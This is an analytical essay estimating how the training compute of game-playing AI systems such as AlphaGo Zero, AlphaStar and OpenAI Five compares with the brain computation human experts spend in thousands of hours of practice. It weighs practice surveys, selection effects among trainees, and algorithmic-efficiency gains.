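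Some of the strongest players have needed less practice. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* (Gobet and Ereku, 2014) reports that Magnus Carlsen, who became world champion in 2013, was a grandmaster at 13, five years after he started playing seriously. Even at 40 hours a week, he would have practiced for only about 10,400 hours in that time. In 2014 he had been playing for 18 years, while the ten players ranked behind him had been playing for 24.6 years on average. Gobet and Ereku attribute his lead to talent. They also note that better books, chess programs and databases have made practice more efficient, so the hours needed to reach a given level have probably fallen.

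Practice hours explain only part of a player's strength. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reports a correlation of 0.42 between practice and rating in the Argentinian data, so practice accounts for about 18% of the variation between players. Some of the rest is measurement error. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* gives a range of 3,000 to 40,000 hours for international-level performers in many fields to reach their peak, which corresponds to 1.1e22 to 1.4e23 FLOP.

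### Go apprentices

Aspiring Go professionals train much like full-time athletes. In Japan these apprentices are called *insei*, and those who qualify in a yearly tournament become professionals, according to *About Insei*, a guide from the Nihon Ki-in, one of the country's Go associations. South Korea has a similar system. AFP's *Dreams of fame at the School of Go* (2016) describes a school in Seoul where many children practise for 12 hours a day and some have left ordinary schooling. Becoming a professional usually takes at least a decade of training, although Lee Sedol, who started at five, did it in seven years.

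No survey like Gobet and Campitelli's exists for these children, so their hours can only be estimated roughly. A child who plays two hours a day from age six, then trains ten hours a day, six days a week from age eleven, has about 19,000 hours by sixteen, or 7e22 FLOP. A professional in his early thirties who has averaged 40 hours a week for 20 years has about 40,000 hours, or 1.4e23 FLOP. Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo, so the higher figure fits him better.

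Exceptional children need far less practice to become professionals. Asia Business Daily's *A New Chapter for Korea Baduk Association* reported in December 2025 that Yoo Hajun had become a professional at nine, breaking a record that had stood for 63 years. But he qualified through a tournament for players under 12, so his result is weak evidence of how much practice an adult professional needs.

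### Professional video gamers

Little direct evidence exists on how long StarCraft II and Dota 2 professionals practise, and the best figures mostly come from other competitive games. *Characteristics of the gut microbiome in esports players* surveyed 63 players, one of whom played StarCraft and the rest League of Legends or Counter-Strike. The professionals among them played about 6 hours a day and had 6.4 years of experience on average. If they had kept up that pace throughout, they would have played about 14,000 hours, or 5e22 FLOP. They probably played less at first, so the true figure is likely somewhat lower.

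Training hours differ widely between countries. In *Sleep Characteristics and Mood of Professional Esports Athletes*, a study of 17 players, a Korean team trained for 13.4 hours a day, an American team for about 6 and an Australian team for about 5. *Daily physical activity, coffee and energy drink consumption, and sleep patterns* reports that a Chinese team trained for 13 hours a day and that a professional career typically lasts three to five years. At 300 days a year, such a career adds up to 11,700 to 19,500 hours, not counting practice before joining a team. An earlier survey of 115 elite players, cited in *The structure of performance and training in esports*, found an average of 5.28 hours a day. At that rate a player reaches 10,000 hours in a little over five years.

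For Dota 2 itself, the evidence is anecdotal. Rondina (2020), in *This Dota 2 pro just played 152 games in only 8 days*, calculated that the professional Igor Filatov played for more than 11 hours a day for eight days, an extreme amount even among professionals. Official matches are a small part of total playing time. Dot Esports' *looking back on 50000 games of competitive dota 2* names two players with more than 1,300 hours each in professional matches, roughly a tenth of the practice estimated above.

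As in chess, hours of practice are a poor predictor of who plays best. *Coaching and talent development in esports* reviews a study which found that the amount of practice explained only a very small part of professionals' performance in the game. The professionals had presumably all practised a great deal already, so this doesn't mean that a beginner could do without practice.

### How many games does an expert see?

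The human side of the experience ratio is the number of games an expert has played. Lee Sedol had probably played around 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). That is about five a day between the ages of 5 and 33, which is plausible if many were quick practice games.

Go players also learn by replaying professional games, reviewing their own with a teacher and solving set problems. Replaying a game takes perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. A professional who spent half of 40,000 hours playing one-hour games and a quarter replaying other people's would have seen 60,000 to 80,000 games, or 12 to 16 million positions at 200 moves a game. Lee's 50,000 games would require a larger share of those hours spent playing, or faster games, but the order of magnitude is the same.

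The speed of play affects the number of games an expert plays much more than it affects the hours spent playing. The FIDE masters in Gobet and Campitelli's sample, who rank just below international masters, played about 19 games of speed chess a week. At five minutes per player, ten years at that rate would add up to nearly 10,000 games but take at most 1,650 hours. Dota 2 players can't play games that quickly. The average professional match lasts a little over 36 minutes, so 10,000 hours allow about 16,500 matches.

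### How much of the brain should count?

The figure of 3.6e22 FLOP counts all the computation in the learner's brain, including activity unrelated to Go, such as keeping the body upright, breathing and seeing the room. AlphaGo Zero's network only evaluated Go positions, and it received each position as a grid of numbers, so it did not have to learn to see the board.

Research on chess gives some evidence that players do not need the whole brain. Gobet and Campitelli review experiments in which players did a second task while working on chess. A visual or spatial task made their chess worse, but a verbal one had no effect. In a study from 1988, extensive damage to the left hemisphere hardly affected how well people played. However, the study had no comparable cases of damage to the right hemisphere, and brain scans have given mixed results. In one scanning study, most players used the right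 side more, while another found activity on both sides or more on the left.

If only half of the brain counts, 10,000 hours take 1.8e22 FLOP, and if a tenth counts, they take 3.6e21. Nobody has measured the true share. Scans show where activity changes when someone plays, but a region that does not change may still contribute. The share is probably larger for StarCraft II than for Go, because a StarCraft II professional has to read a crowded screen and work a mouse and keyboard quickly and precisely.

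Estimates of the computation a human expert spends usually count the whole brain, because the share used for the game is unknown. This probably overstates the human total by a factor of between two and ten. Researchers' operation counts for machines leave out any chip capacity that the game did not use, so a consistent human figure would count only the part of the brain used for the game. The fact that a person cannot rent out the rest of the brain during a game would be a good reason to count all of it only if the comparison were about cost.

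### Opponents, sleep and childhood

AlphaGo Zero's total covers the moves of both sides, since the network played against itself, while a person's 10,000 hours cover only one. The masters in the Argentinian sample spent 6,727 of their 11,053 hours with other people. Counting a second brain for those hours raises the total from 4.0e22 to 6.4e22 FLOP. But the opponent was also learning, and splitting the computation for those hours between the two learners returns the total to 4.0e22 FLOP. The choice changes the total by less than a factor of two.

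Learning may also continue away from the board. Sleep helps the brain retain what a person practised during the day, and many players think about positions between practice sessions. Counting every second of ten years of learning, asleep or awake, gives 3.2e23 FLOP, about nine times the 10,000-hour figure. This is surely an overestimate, because the brain spends most of those seconds on other things.

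Childhood adds more computation than practice does. AlphaGo Zero's network started from random numbers, whereas a five-year-old who sits down to learn Go can already recognise shapes, follow instructions and understand what it means to win. Five years of brain activity at 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 1.6e23 FLOP, more than four times the total for 10,000 hours of practice. Counting all brain activity up to about the age of 32 gives the 1e24 FLOP of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which already includes the practice.

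A child's first years prepare it for speech, friendship, school and every other game as well as Go, so it makes sense to divide the computation from those years among everything that benefits, which leaves Go with a very small share. Some of it belongs in the total because nobody learns Go without a childhood, but counting all of it toward Go would mean counting it again in full toward chess, cooking and driving.

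Starting age seems to matter for chess skill. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with only one in 55 of those who started later. Starting age was still linked to rating when they allowed for total practice. A young brain may gain more from an hour of chess than an adult one, although children who start early may also have more talent or keener parents. If young brains do learn faster, the same hours of practice would not make an adult as good, and hours alone leave out something that made the expert's learning possible.

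### Teachers, books and accumulated theory

A person does not have to discover how to play well. By their own account, 81% of the Argentinian players had had coaching, including every international master and grandmaster, and the players owned 66 chess books on average. Gobet and Campitelli fitted this equation to their data:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player has had a coach

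Under this equation, ten times as much practice with others adds 243 points, and having had a coach adds 168. To gain 168 points without a coach, a player would need about five times as much practice with others, since 10 to the power of 168/243 is 4.9. The effect of coaching may be smaller, because promising players are more likely to find a coach. But if coaching does help, a coached expert spends fewer hours learning than the same person would need without a coach.

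One way to count this help is to include the teacher's own time. That would at most double the total, if the learner had a private teacher for every hour. A teacher with 20 pupils would add 5%.

The knowledge that the teacher passes on took much more computation to produce. *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) describes a data set of 73,522 games that Go professionals played between 1940 and early 2017. If an average game lasted five hours and both players were thinking throughout, the thinking in those games comes to 735,000 hours, or 2.6e24 FLOP. A student can replay one of these games in a quarter of an hour. Go is thousands of years old, so these games are only a small part of the play from which its theory developed.

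It makes little sense to attribute all of this computation to one student, because everyone who studies the game uses the records. South Korea had about 300 professionals in 2016. Divided among them alone, the computation would come to 9e21 FLOP each, about a quarter of the 10,000-hour total. Each person's share gets smaller as more people use the theory.

Whether to count the knowledge a human expert gets from other people depends on which machine the expert is compared with. AlphaGo's total leaves out the learning of the people it imitated, so a comparison with it can leave out this knowledge on both sides. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules, so its closest human equivalent would be someone who became a champion without ever reading a book or meeting a stronger player. No such person exists, and the figure for human learners with access to theory is too low for a strict comparison with AlphaGo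 Zero. The coaching result suggests a factor of about five for one kind of help, but nobody knows the factor for all kinds combined.

### Evolution

Some people argue that training a neural network should be compared with evolution, because hundreds of millions of years of trial and error shaped the newborn brain. Adding Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP for all animal brains would make the human total about 3e18 times larger, so the hours of practice would barely affect it.

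There are good reasons to leave evolution's computation out of the human total. Go is about 3,000 years old, which is too short a time for evolution to have adapted anyone to it. The human genome holds only about 6 billion bits of information, whereas the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's layout and the way it learns, much as DeepMind's researchers chose AlphaGo Zero's network layout and training algorithm. Those researchers' brains are products of evolution too, so it would be inconsistent to count evolution for the player but not for the engineers. Counting it for both gives two totals of about 1e41 FLOP, which are too large to show any difference in the computation spent learning Go.

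Evolution may have given people a general ability to learn quickly from few examples. The 10,000 hours depend on that ability, but the human figure doesn't include the computation involved in evolving it.

### The players who did not make it

All the totals so far cover one person who succeeded. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that this leaves out most of the computation. For an ordinary skill such as recognising objects in photographs, the computation of one brain is a fair measure because nearly everyone succeeds. But no one knows in advance which child will become a Go champion, so a society has to train a great many children, nearly all of whom will never become champions. By contrast, one training run of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which had to work out the rules for itself, produced a system of champion strength.

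Branwen's lower estimate is that it takes tens of thousands of apprentices in full-time Go schools to produce each world champion. His middle estimate counts the hundred million or so people who know how to play, and his upper one counts the 1.4 billion people in the countries that produce champions. A champion also declines after five or ten years and a new one has to be trained, whereas a trained network keeps its strength without further training. He concludes that the human figure should be multiplied by at least 10,000, which gives 3.6e26 FLOP.

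The larger multipliers overstate the total, because most of those people never spent 10,000 hours on Go. If a hundred million casual players spent 100 hours each, they used 3.6e28 FLOP between them, a hundredth of what they would have used at 10,000 hours each.

The lower estimate can be checked against figures for Korean schools. In 2016 the Korean association estimated that about 1,000 children were studying in specialist Go schools, and it admitted 15 new professionals a year. If each child trains for 3,000 hours a year, they train for 3 million hours a year in total, or 200,000 for every new professional. That is 7.2e23 FLOP, 20 times the 10,000-hour figure. The odds are similar in China, where more than 500 young players competed for 20 places in a year, according to *Lesson 154* (Nam, 2008).

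Producing a world champion takes more computation. On these figures, Korea and China together produced about 35 professionals a year, and Japan a few more. If one of them becomes the world's best player every five to ten years, there are 200 to 400 professionals for each champion. At 200,000 hours per professional, the total is 1.4e26 to 2.9e26 FLOP, or 4,000 to 8,000 times the figure for one person, so Branwen's estimate of 10,000 is about right for producing a champion.

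Whether it is also an estimate of what learning takes is another matter. Several replies to Branwen question this.

The schools' odds partly reflect a quota. China's association passed every player who qualified, 16 in the first year and 7 in 1995, until it fixed the number at 20 from 2000. It also barred men over 17 and women over 20, and checked applicants' bones to verify their ages. If every child in these schools became much stronger, there would still be 20 places and one world champion. The odds therefore depend on how many people want a title as well as how hard it is to reach a given strength.

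Chess masters provide a better test, since any number of players can reach 2,200 points. The 89 Argentinian players who reported their hours had practised for nearly 1.2 million hours in total, and at least 34 of them became masters. That is about 35,000 hours for each master, or 1.3e23 FLOP, about three times what the masters themselves needed. The true multiplier is probably larger, because the researchers recruited people who were still playing in clubs and tournaments and so missed anyone who had given up. Master level is also far below world champion level, but for reaching a fixed and fairly high standard, the evidence supports a multiplier nearer to 10 than to 10,000.

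Another reply is that the unsuccessful trainees' training is not wasted. Most end up far stronger than ordinary players, and many go on to teach. They were also the champion's training partners, which partly supports Branwen, since AlphaStar's total includes all 12 agents in its league and the rivals in a Go school play a similar role.

Critics also object that a human brain learns far more than Go. Professionals can cook and recognise their friends, so their brains are solving a different problem from a system that only plays Go. Branwen answers that nobody pays a Go champion for anything but Go, so the other abilities are a disadvantage. That is true for someone who only wants a Go player. It is less convincing for anyone who wants to know how efficiently brains learn, because the computation spent learning to cook produced the ability to cook.

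If failed apprentices count toward the human total, failed and preliminary runs should count toward the machine total. Branwen accepts that research usually takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final run, though sometimes less than the final run. He replies that this is small compared with a factor of 10,000, and that developers do the research only once. His claim that one run is enough holds better for board games than for video games. AlphaStar's league was a single large run, and it ended below the best professionals.

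The selection argument is strongest as an account of what it takes for the world to have a champion. One person's practice is still the better measure of the computation needed to learn the game, multiplied by perhaps three to twenty because only some learners reach the standard.

The table gives the human total under each way of counting, with the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s throughout.

| What the total includes | Basis | FLOP |
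|---|---|---|
| Practice, a tenth of the brain | 10,000 hours | 3.6e21 |
| Practice, whole brain | 10,000 hours | 3.6e22 |
| Practice, range for international performers | 3,000 to 40,000 hours | 1.1e22 to 1.4e23 |
| Practice plus a share of recorded Go theory | 10,000 hours, with theory split among 300 professionals | 4.5e22 |
| Practice plus opponents' brains | Argentinian chess masters | 6.4e22 |
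| All practice in the chess sample, per master | 35,000 hours | 1.3e23 |
| Practice plus the first five years of life | 10,000 hours | 2.0e23 |
| Every second of a ten-year apprenticeship | Including sleep | 3.2e23 |
| All trainees, per new Go professional | 200,000 hours | 7.2e23 |
| Whole life to about 32 | Cotra's lifetime anchor | 1e24 |
| All trainees, per Go world champion | 200 to 400 professionals | 1.4e26 to 2.9e26 |
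| Branwen's minimum for a champion | 10,000 times one person's practice | 3.6e26 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 |

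## What is the ratio between the two?

AlphaGo Zero's training took about 4.4 times as much computation as 10,000 hours of human practice. OpenAI estimates the training at about 1.6e23 FLOP, and a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 3.6e22 FLOP in 10,000 hours. For the other game-playing systems, the ratio ranges from about 0.003 to 11, and most are between 0.1 and 10. The systems needed far more practice than people did, often thousands of times as much, and their total computation is close to a person's only because their networks are tiny compared with a brain.

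### The compute ratio for each system

OpenAI published enough detail to narrow the range of 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP for OpenAI Five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that adjusting the network had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (6.7e22 FLOP) by the time the system beat OG in April 2019. This figure excludes the forward passes that chose the heroes' actions. If the training algorithm used each moment of play once, those passes add a third, for a total of 8.9e22 FLOP.

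The true total could be somewhat higher. OpenAI spent about as much on the chips that ran the forward passes as on the chips that adjusted the network, and if both groups did equal amounts of arithmetic, the total would be 1.3e23 FLOP. OpenAI also spent a similar amount on ordinary processors to run the matches, but the human total excludes the computation that runs a professional's games.

OpenAI also changed the game version, the network or its inputs more than twenty times while training OpenAI Five. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final set-up. Adjusting Rerun's parameters took 150 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.7e22 FLOP in total once the forward passes are included. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It used a fifth as much compute as the first run, but relied on design choices that OpenAI had worked out during that run.

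The table divides each system's training compute by 3.6e22 FLOP.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1e20 to 4e20 | 0.003 to 0.01 | Beat the European Go champion |
| AlphaGo Zero, until it passed AlphaGo Lee | 1.3e22 | 0.4 | Above the program that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2e22 to 5e22 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
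| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.6e23 to 3.3e23 | 4.4 to 9 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5e21 to 1e22 | 0.14 to 0.3 | Beat Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, Go | 1.7e23 to 3.8e23 | 5 to 11 | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaStar | 5e22 to 2e23 | 1.4 to 5.6 | Above 99.8% of players, below the best professionals |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7e22 to 1.3e23 | 1.8 to 3.7 | Beat the world champions, with a limited choice of heroes |
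| Rerun | 1.3e22 to 2.6e22 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

AlphaGo's ratio is misleadingly low because the system began by imitating 160,000 games between strong players. If each game lasted half an hour and both players thought throughout, they spent a total of 160,000 hours thinking. That is 5.8e23 FLOP, more than a thousand times AlphaGo's training compute.

For the video games, the ratio depends on how many people are counted on the human side. OpenAI Five played as a whole team, and five professionals with 10,000 hours each account for 1.8e23 FLOP. Compared with a human team, the ratio is about 0.5 for OpenAI Five and about 0.1 for Rerun. AlphaStar's league produced three finished players, one for each race, while a professional usually specialises in one. Dividing Cotra's figure of 1e23 FLOP for the league by three gives a ratio of 0.9 per player.

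### How far the ratio can move

The ratio depends most on the brain's computing rate. The next table shows the ratio for AlphaGo Zero, which used 1.6e23 FLOP in training, under three values for that rate and five ways of counting the human total.

| Human computation counted | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours, a tenth of the brain | 4,400 | 44 | 0.44 |
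| 10,000 hours, whole brain | 440 | 4.4 | 0.044 |
| 40,000 hours, whole brain | 110 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| Whole life to about 32 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| All trainees, per Go world champion | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |

The rates of 1e13 and 1e17 are the ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but other estimates go much higher. Carey used estimates collected by AI Impacts, which range from 3e13 to 1e25 FLOP/s with a median of 1e18. At that median, AlphaGo Zero's ratio falls to 0.004. The highest estimates are for simulating the brain's chemistry, and Carey notes that a simulation may need much more computation than the brain uses for thinking.

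The ratio for AlphaGo Zero equals one if the brain runs at 4.4e15 FLOP/s. For every system in the first table except AlphaGo, this break-even rate is between 1.4e14 and 1.1e16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. The evidence about brains is therefore too weak to settle whether these systems used more or less computation than a person.

Comparisons between machines don't depend on the uncertain estimate of the brain's computing rate. AlphaZero used perhaps 35 times as much computation to learn Go as to learn chess. The machine totals are also the most certain part of the human-machine comparison, since estimates for a given run mostly agree within a factor of two to four.

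### From practice to compute

The opening comparison of AlphaStar with a human lifetime linked the experience ratio to the compute ratio through the machine's FLOP per subjective second. That figure combines two things: the size of the network and the extra work that training involves. To separate them, suppose that a machine practises for M seconds of subjective time and a person practises for H seconds. Let f be the FLOP per subjective second that the network needs to choose its actions at human pace, with one forward pass for each action. Let k be the training overhead, meaning the number of times that amount which training takes once it includes search and learning. If the brain runs at b FLOP/s, then

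machine's training compute = M × f × k

human learning compute = H × b

and dividing one by the other gives

compute ratio = (M ÷ H) × (f ÷ b) × k

where M ÷ H is the experience ratio. The human side has no overhead factor because b already covers learning. On the machine side, if the system runs n forward passes to choose each action, and the training algorithm learns from each action r times at a cost of about three forward passes, then

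k = n + 3r

For AlphaGo Zero, the calculation has to take the number of games and the FLOP from the same run. The 40-day run produced 29 million games. At one hour per game, the pace Carey used when he put 2.5 million games at about 300 years of play, that is 29 million hours, or 2,900 times a person's 10,000. With 211 moves per game, the average from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, the network makes a move every 17 seconds, because it plays both sides. One forward pass takes 3.3e10 FLOP, so f is 1.93e9 FLOP/s, about two millionths of the brain's rate. The search used 1,600 passes for each move, and learning added only a few more, so k is about 1,600:

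2,900 × 0.00000193 × 1,600 = 9.0

This agrees with the operation count for the 40-day run, 3.3e23 FLOP, which is about 9 times the human total. The assumption of one hour per game doesn't affect the result, because assuming two hours would double the experience ratio and halve f.

Dividing one run's compute by the other run's number of games gives the wrong compute per game. Carey's essay includes both OpenAI's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which appears to describe the 40-day run, and the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.3e16 FLOP per game, six times what a game in the three-day run took.

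OpenAI Five had no search, so its overhead is much smaller. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. That is 394 million hours, or 39,400 times a person's 10,000. Spreading the 6.7e22 FLOP of adjustments over those years gives 4.7e10 FLOP for each second of play, and a third of that, 1.56e10, is the cost of the forward passes. The network's size supports this figure. It had about 159 million parameters, each of which takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, and it ran for five heroes 7.5 times a second, which comes to 1.2e10 FLOP/s. With one pass to act and the equivalent of three to learn, k is 4:

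39,400 × 0.0000156 × 4 = 2.5

The table sets these two runs beside Rerun, whose practice time comes from the size and number of its training steps.

| Run | Experience ratio | Network's FLOP/s ÷ brain's | Training overhead | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 2,900 | 1.93e-6 | 1,600 | 9.0 |
| OpenAI Five | 39,400 | 1.56e-5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rerun | 6,500 | 1.84e-5 | 4 | 0.5 |

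OpenAI Five practised about 14 times as long as AlphaGo Zero and still used less computation, because it didn't search.

### Why the machines needed so much more practice

The identity shows how a machine can get thousands of times as much practice as a person with a similar amount of computation, but not why the machine needs that much. Cotra suggests that people learn faster because they can reason about what an experience implies. A player who loses a fight in Dota 2 can work out that she attacked too early and avoid that mistake in the next match. The standard training algorithm makes the same kind of small correction for every example, so it needs many examples before a lesson noticeably changes how the network plays.

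Some of OpenAI's experiments illustrate how little the algorithm learns from each example. Berner and colleagues trained at an eighth of Rerun's scale for about a week and varied how many times the algorithm learned from each moment of play. Using each moment two or three times could make training twice as slow, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. In the full-scale runs, they therefore aimed to use each moment about once. A human professional, by contrast, can study one lost match for an hour and replay it the following week.

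Some of the extra practice came from OpenAI's choice to finish training sooner. In the same set of experiments, a system that used eight times as much play for each update of the network reached a given skill level in about 40% as many updates, so it needed 3.2 times as much play in total. OpenAI accepted this because Rerun took two months, while a run with the smaller amount of play per update might have taken five or more. The experiments covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues expected the waste to shrink as the system improved.

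A machine that starts from random play also has to learn things that no person learns from the game itself, such as that walking towards an objective is better than wandering. Even with rewards for small achievements, OpenAI's system needed thousands of years of play.

### How many years did OpenAI Five play?

Forecasters usually quote Cotra's counts of machine experience, which don't obviously agree with OpenAI's. Cotra credits AlphaStar with 400,000 subjective years, or about 10,000 lifetimes of a billion seconds, and OpenAI Five with 7,000 years, or about 200 lifetimes. OpenAI's figure for OpenAI Five is more than six times as high, at 45,000 years, or about 1,400 lifetimes.

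The likely explanation is that Cotra's figure describes Rerun. Rerun went through about 56,000 versions of its network, with 32 adjustments per version and 983,040 moments of play behind each adjustment. Each moment lasted four frames of the game, or 0.133 seconds:

56,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 0.133 seconds = 2.3e11 seconds

That is about 7,400 years, close to Cotra's 7,000. The compute figures also suggest that Cotra's number matches Rerun rather than OpenAI Five. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days over 7,400 years of play, or 5.5e10 FLOP per second of play. OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days over 45,000 years, or 4.7e10 FLOP per second. The two rates should be similar because the runs trained nearly the same network. Pairing 770 petaflop/s-days with 7,000 years would give 3e11, which is far too high.

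A calculation from the training steps also supports OpenAI's number. By early April 2019, OpenAI Five had been updated about 220,000 times, with each update using 1 to 3 million moments of play. This gives between 29,000 and 94,000 years of play, before allowing for moments that the algorithm used more than once.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a year of play. In June 2018, OpenAI announced that the system played 180 years of games against itself every day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that this became 900 years a day if each of the five bots counted separately. Counting each hero separately turns 45,000 years into 225,000. This is reasonable because a person controls one hero in a match, but a comparison with a human team then has to count all five people. If both teams in a match provided training data, the actual match time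 would be lower than any of these figures.

None of this changes the compute ratio, as long as the FLOP per second uses the same unit of play, but it does change the experience ratio. Depending on the run and the unit, the machine had 6,500 to 197,000 times as much practice as one person with 10,000 hours.

AlphaStar's 400,000 years of play is harder to check. To play that much in 44 days, each of the league's 12 agents would have needed to play about 277,000 matches at once, around the clock at normal speed, or fewer at a higher speed. If Cotra's figure is right, AlphaStar played for about 350,000 times a professional's 10,000 hours. Its compute ratio of about 2.8 doesn't depend on how much it played, because the estimate of 1e23 FLOP comes from its chips and their running time. If AlphaStar played less than Cotra estimated, it used more computation per second of play.

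### At what level of play?

The ratios so far compare every machine with a human expert who has 10,000 hours of practice, regardless of how well the machine played. This makes them hard to interpret, because the machines finished training at different skill levels. AlphaGo Zero kept training long after it had passed the best human players, while AlphaStar never reached their level.

Go allows the closest match. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol, after about 2.5 million games and 1.3e22 FLOP. Lee himself had probably practised for about 40,000 hours, or 1.4e23 FLOP. The ratio is 0.09, so AlphaGo Zero used about a tenth of the computation that Lee's brain had spent on the game. It had played about 50 times as many games as Lee, who had played some 50,000. AlphaGo Lee won its match 4–1, so AlphaGo Zero may already have been somewhat above Lee's level at this point.

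OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018 at The International, the largest Dota 2 tournament. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and OpenAI attributed the change to eight times as much training compute. An eighth of the final total is about 1.1e22 FLOP, or 0.3 times one professional's computation. The system therefore needed between 0.3 and 2.5 times that computation to catch up with the best teams.

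Even in April 2019, the human champions could do things that OpenAI Five could not. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided the order in which its heroes bought items. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. In games open to the public, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, though opponents abandoned nearly half of the games it won, and 29 teams beat it at least once.

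The last stages of training take a lot of compute. Rerun's skill rating reached 210 after 15,000 versions, 245 after 43,000 and 258 after 54,000. On this scale, a player rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games. The final 11,000 versions took a fifth of Rerun's compute and produced a player that would beat version 43,000 in roughly 90% of games. The ratio can therefore be noticeably lower if it leaves out the last part of training.

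AlphaStar's ratio of 2.8 is probably too low, because a person probably needs fewer hours to reach its rank than to become a champion. If 5,000 hours are enough, the ratio rises to 5.6. AlphaZero's ratio of 0.14 to 0.3 compares a superhuman player with a human expert, since no person has ever played chess as well as the finished system. AlphaZero presumably needed less computation than that to match a grandmaster.

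### People and machines at the same level

OpenAI researchers Hilton, Tang and Schulman later compared how much practice people and machines need to reach the same score. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), they trained networks of many sizes on several games and fitted a formula that relates performance to network size and amount of practice. They then used the formula to predict how fast an infinitely wide network would learn, which gives an estimate of the least practice their training method would need at any network size.

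One of the games was StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which the player earns a point for each enemy destroyed and a bonus for finishing the level. The researchers trained networks from a 64th of the standard size to eight times the standard size, each for 200 million interactions, where an interaction is one step in which the network sees the game and acts. They found that a person playing at a slowed-down three frames a second can reach an average score of about 20 after a few rounds. An infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, around 10,000 times as many as the person. If each interaction is one frame, the person takes about ten minutes, and the network would take 69 days of continuous play at the same speed. The largest real network needed about twice as much practice again.

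Hilton and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. Much of the difficulty of StarPilot is learning to recognise basic shapes on the screen, which people can do from early childhood.

Their other comparison used a one-on-one version of Dota 2. The researchers trained networks for between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion interactions. They then estimated, crudely by their own account, that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match the infinitely wide network after 5 billion interactions. By their estimate, the network needed 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a person.

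That factor fits if each interaction lasts one frame of the game, a thirtieth of a second, because 5 billion frames last about 46,000 hours. OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth frame. If the one-on-one system did the same, 5 billion interactions would last about 185,000 hours and the factor would be 370 to 3,700.

The Dota 2 comparison may be fairer than the one for StarPilot, because the network receives the positions and health of the units as numbers and doesn't have to learn to recognize them from images. People still bring a lot of knowledge to the game, such as the idea that a badly hurt character should retreat. The comparison also stops at the level of a fairly new player, since even 500 hours is a twentieth of an expert's practice. This may be one reason why the factor here is so much lower than OpenAI Five's 39,400. Others are that OpenAI Five was a real network of limited size,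 that it learned the full five-player game, and that OpenAI used more play than necessary so that training would finish sooner.

The factors of 100 to 1,000 and 10,000 are experience ratios and cannot be converted into compute ratios, because an infinitely wide network would use an infinite amount of computation. For a rough sense of scale, a network the size of OpenAI Five's, controlling a single hero, would use about 6.4e18 FLOP over 5 billion interactions, while a person's brain performs 1.8e20 to 1.8e21 FLOP in 50 to 500 hours. The ratio of the network's computation to the brain's would be between 0.004 and 0.04. The real ratio would be somewhat higher, because a network of limited size learns more slowly than an infinitely wide one, but the network would need about thirty times as much practice to bring even the higher figure up to one.

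All of these networks started with random parameters. Hilton and colleagues expect a smaller gap in practice for networks that have already learned something useful elsewhere, as people have before their first match.

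## Does the ratio change with better methods or a different skill?

Better methods can lower the ratio by a factor of a hundred or more. By OpenAI's figure, training AlphaGo Zero took 4.4 times as much computation as a person's brain does in 10,000 hours of practice. By 2019, an open-source Go program called KataGo had surpassed a copy of AlphaGo Zero's design using about a tenth of the person's total, and perhaps only a twenty-fifth. The ratio also depends on the skill, since a machine can learn some tasks with only as much computation as a brain does in minutes. The famous ratios near one also depend partly on money, because a laboratory that wants an impressive result can keep training for as long as its budget allows.

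### Reaching the same level with less

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later systems needed to match an earlier system's performance. They excluded any compute used to go beyond that level. Two of their examples are games.

In Go, they estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to match it about a year later. OpenAI's tally gave AlphaZero 4.4 times less compute in total, and AlphaZero caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

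4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 = 7.9

This puts AlphaZero's compute at the point of catching up at about 2e22 FLOP, and its ratio at 0.6.

AlphaZero probably reduced training compute by less than a factor of 4.4. That figure seems to use the total for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports a match against the version that had trained for three days, in which AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games. The three-day run took 2e22 to 5e22 FLOP, so if that was the level AlphaZero matched, it saved a factor of 2.5 at most.

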